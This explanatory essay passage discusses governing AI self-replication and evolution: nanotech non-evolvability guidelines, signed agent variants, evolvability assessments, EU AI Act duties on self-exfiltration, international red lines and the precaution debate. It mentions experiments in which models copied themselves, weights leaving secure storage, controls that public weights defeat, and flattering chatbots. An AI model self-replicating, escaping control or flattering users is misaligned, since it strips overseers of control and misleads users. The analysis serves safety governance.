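More than 20 years ago, nanotechnologists considered how to build replicators that cannot evolve, because they were worried about molecular machines that might one day copy themselves. The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, began drafting guidelines at a workshop in February 1999 that included Eric Drexler. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage evolution in any self-replicating manufacturing system, and mutation outside sealed laboratories.

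One rule is that a replicator should encrypt its own blueprint, so that any copying error turns the blueprint into noise. If an unencrypted blueprint has 10,000 symbols and one is wrong, the other 9,999 are still right, and the machine may work slightly better or worse than its parent. With the right kind of encryption, one wrong symbol scrambles the whole blueprint when it is decrypted, though many common methods would scramble only a small part. Errors still happen, but they produce machines that don't work instead of slightly different offspring, so selection has no small changes to accumulate.

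Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, made "Design for Nonevolvability" a requirement for any acceptable replicator. But they also passed on a warning from Chris Phoenix, a fellow nanotechnology researcher, that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault, even if the blueprint had not changed. In von Neumann's terms, the fault is in the constructor rather than the tape, so encrypting the tape would not prevent it.

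Other safeguards in the guidelines limit how machines copy themselves. A machine might carry no blueprint and receive its instructions by radio, or depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, argues that manufacturers do not need self-sufficient replicators. Specialised factory tools could do the work, and outside the factory they would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Compliance with the guidelines was voluntary, and organisations were to score themselves from 0 to 5. The safeguards remain untried because nobody has built the machines.

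Computers already copy ordinary software exactly, so for AI the concern is deliberate changes, made by people or by agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. Digital signatures are the closest counterpart to the encrypted blueprint. A developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from an agent's files, and a computer checks the signature before running them. The check fails if the agent has changed even one character. Rana and Singh want developers to sign every variant of an agent and to be able to revoke any of them.

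Signatures work only on computers that check them, and they depend on somebody deciding what to sign. If a company's software automatically signed every variant that passed a test, heritable variation would return. Many users would want such variation, because an agent that keeps notes and improves its tools is more useful than one that cannot change.

### Removing the advantage of selfish traits

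In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks bases his remedies on the assumption that AI systems will keep multiplying and changing. He proposes that developers design the agents' motives carefully, limit what the agents can do, and set up institutions that reward cooperation.

Evolution can remove the motives that designers give AI systems. *Robot Evolution* considers designing robots that do not want to reproduce outside the centre, but warns that the staff would have to check every new robot for the intended values. Suppose one copy in 1,000 loses such a motive, and losing it lets a system leave 5 per cent more copies. Without checks, systems that lack the motive become the majority after about 80 generations. If losing it made no difference to reproduction, that would take about 690 generations.

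Limits on what an AI agent can do affect whether a selfish trait helps it reproduce. If an agent cannot rent a computer to run copies of itself, wanting to rent one does not help it reproduce, so selection neither favours nor removes the desire. The desire could still matter if somebody later lifted the limit.

Institutions can go further by rewarding cooperation, but in Lo and Zhao's model this works only if people can tell cooperative systems from ones that fake cooperation. Competition is another difficulty, because a company that restrains its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even so, only remedies of this kind help with selection in the breeder scenario. A ban on self-replicating agents, for example, would not affect a flattering chatbot that a company keeps because people use it more.

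### Assessing whether a system could evolve

A regulator would need a way to tell which systems these rules should cover. In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" in a letter responding to Müller and colleagues. The assessor would examine an AI model together with the software around it to determine whether the whole can "become a lineage". This would involve checking for the five properties described earlier, which range from creating new instances without human involvement to acting on the outside world.

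Developers of high-impact agents would also keep lineage records, much like a breeder's pedigrees. These would cover prompts, memories, tools, merged models, the reward models used in training, and the settings with which each system runs. Before release, an agent would have to meet these conditions:

- It cannot obtain cloud computers on its own.
- It cannot deploy itself without supervision.
- Its variants carry signatures that the developer can revoke.
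- It runs in an isolated environment, and somebody independent logs its riskier actions.
- It passes shutdown tests, set in advance, in conditions unlike those of its training.

Rana and Singh call these rules thresholds, but the rules are yes-or-no and have no numbers attached. Their letter reports no data, and they do not explain how many of the five properties a system needs, or how strongly it must have them, before the rules apply. They also do not test whether two assessors would agree about the same system.

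The Darwin Gödel Machine would probably score highly even though the researchers controlled all the copying. The first two release conditions handle this case better than the five properties do, because they concern whether a system can obtain computers and start copies without a person. If the assessment is ever tested, the test could check whether those two conditions account for most of its usefulness.

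### Laws and red lines

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among those that need attention. A recital explains a law but creates no duty by itself. The relevant duties are in Article 55, which covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers those providers a way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to treat a model's ability to self-replicate as a possible source of systemic risk. They must always consider loss of control, which the code defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also keep a register of every device and location that holds a model's unreleased weights, and set up alerts for when anyone copies the weights to a device the company does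 not manage. If a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, the company must normally send the authorities a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not prohibit models that can replicate themselves. Each company writes its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The code is also optional, and providers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may shape expectations in other countries.

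These rules cover few companies. In a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the people who led the drafting of the safety chapter write that they assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion weights would exceed the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens. A model of that size completed the chain of three copies in Air and colleagues' experiment. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to whether a model can copy itself. According to Quillette, Boudry and Müller's team agree that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence, and a threshold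 that selects the largest models has a similar bias.

The clearest rule against self-replication has no legal force. It comes from the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists and governance experts, produced in Beijing in March 2024. The statement would forbid any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

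The wording is broad enough to cover new systems of similar or greater ability as well as exact copies, so it would apply to an AI that designed its successor without any Darwinian selection. It also rules out the ability to replicate, even if a system never uses it. Whether existing models have crossed the line depends on what counts as assistance. In the replication experiments of 2025 and 2026, people gave the main instructions and supplied the target computers, but the agents worked out the rest.

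The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a later meeting in Venice on enforcement, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* asks developers to give that proof to their national authorities. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave unauthorised self-replication as an example of a red line. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists loss of control among seven areas that might need red lines, but notes that its specific proposals did not have the participants' full consensus.

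### The dispute over precaution

Whether to adopt such rules before anyone has seen AI evolve in the wild depends partly on how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. Under this principle, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They argue that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Concordia AI's chief executive used the same principle to argue for international red lines.

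Boudry replies that the principle is biased against new technology because it ignores the benefits people lose when they go without that technology. In his view, fear of nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them. He also thinks the principle may be incoherent. He expects people to need domesticated AIs to hunt down feral ones, so a rule that held back AI in general could make the worst case it was meant to prevent more likely.

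He still accepts some precaution, along the lines of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle", which allows strong measures when a risk is terrible and irreversible. If the most worried experts are right, he writes, even permanent bliss would not be worth the gamble. But he doubts that expertise in machine learning is enough to judge whether they are right, because the question also depends on what it means for a system to have goals.

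Boudry's examples are a stronger objection to the rule about worst outcomes than to the Rio Declaration, whose reference to "cost-effective" measures already requires people to consider drawbacks. Measures also differ greatly in how much they sacrifice. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would sacrifice little, because hardly any useful product needs to spread without its owner's permission, much as Jacobstein thought factories could manage without replicators. Boudry can therefore support that ban without accepting the rule. His objection is strong against central control over every copy of every model, which would sacrifice far more.

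The two sides also draw different lessons from COVID-19. Müller and colleagues write that people knew every conceivable route by which such diseases emerge and could have restricted these routes with stricter regulation. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed them all, and expects dangerous feral AIs to be equally hard to predict. If he is right, that is a reason to prefer general rules about copying over a list of forbidden traits.

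### Control after the weights are public

Complete control over copying is at least conceivable while only the developer holds a model's weights. Once the developer publishes them, no register can list every copy. The register in the code of practice reflects this limit and covers only unreleased weights. Revoking a signature also does not delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

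Control could then mean deciding which models to publish. A developer could test whether a model can install itself on a new computer, and withhold the weights if it can. It is too late to withhold the Qwen models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' experiment, because they were already public.

People could also control the reproduction of AI systems by controlling the computers that run the copies. Companies that rent out chips could require a person to approve each rental. This might restrain a model that needs eight data-centre chips, but a model with 27 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good home graphics card.

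The remaining option is a law against releasing self-replicating agents. Like the laws against malware, it would deter people but not make the act impossible. The Foresight Institute warned that a ban which is 99.99 per cent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. If a million people download a model, 0.01 per cent is 100 people. Their releases would correspond to the 100 escapes in the table above, so the outcome would depend on how quickly defenders removed the copies. It may be worse than the table shows, because someone who releases an agent on purpose can also design its copies to vary.
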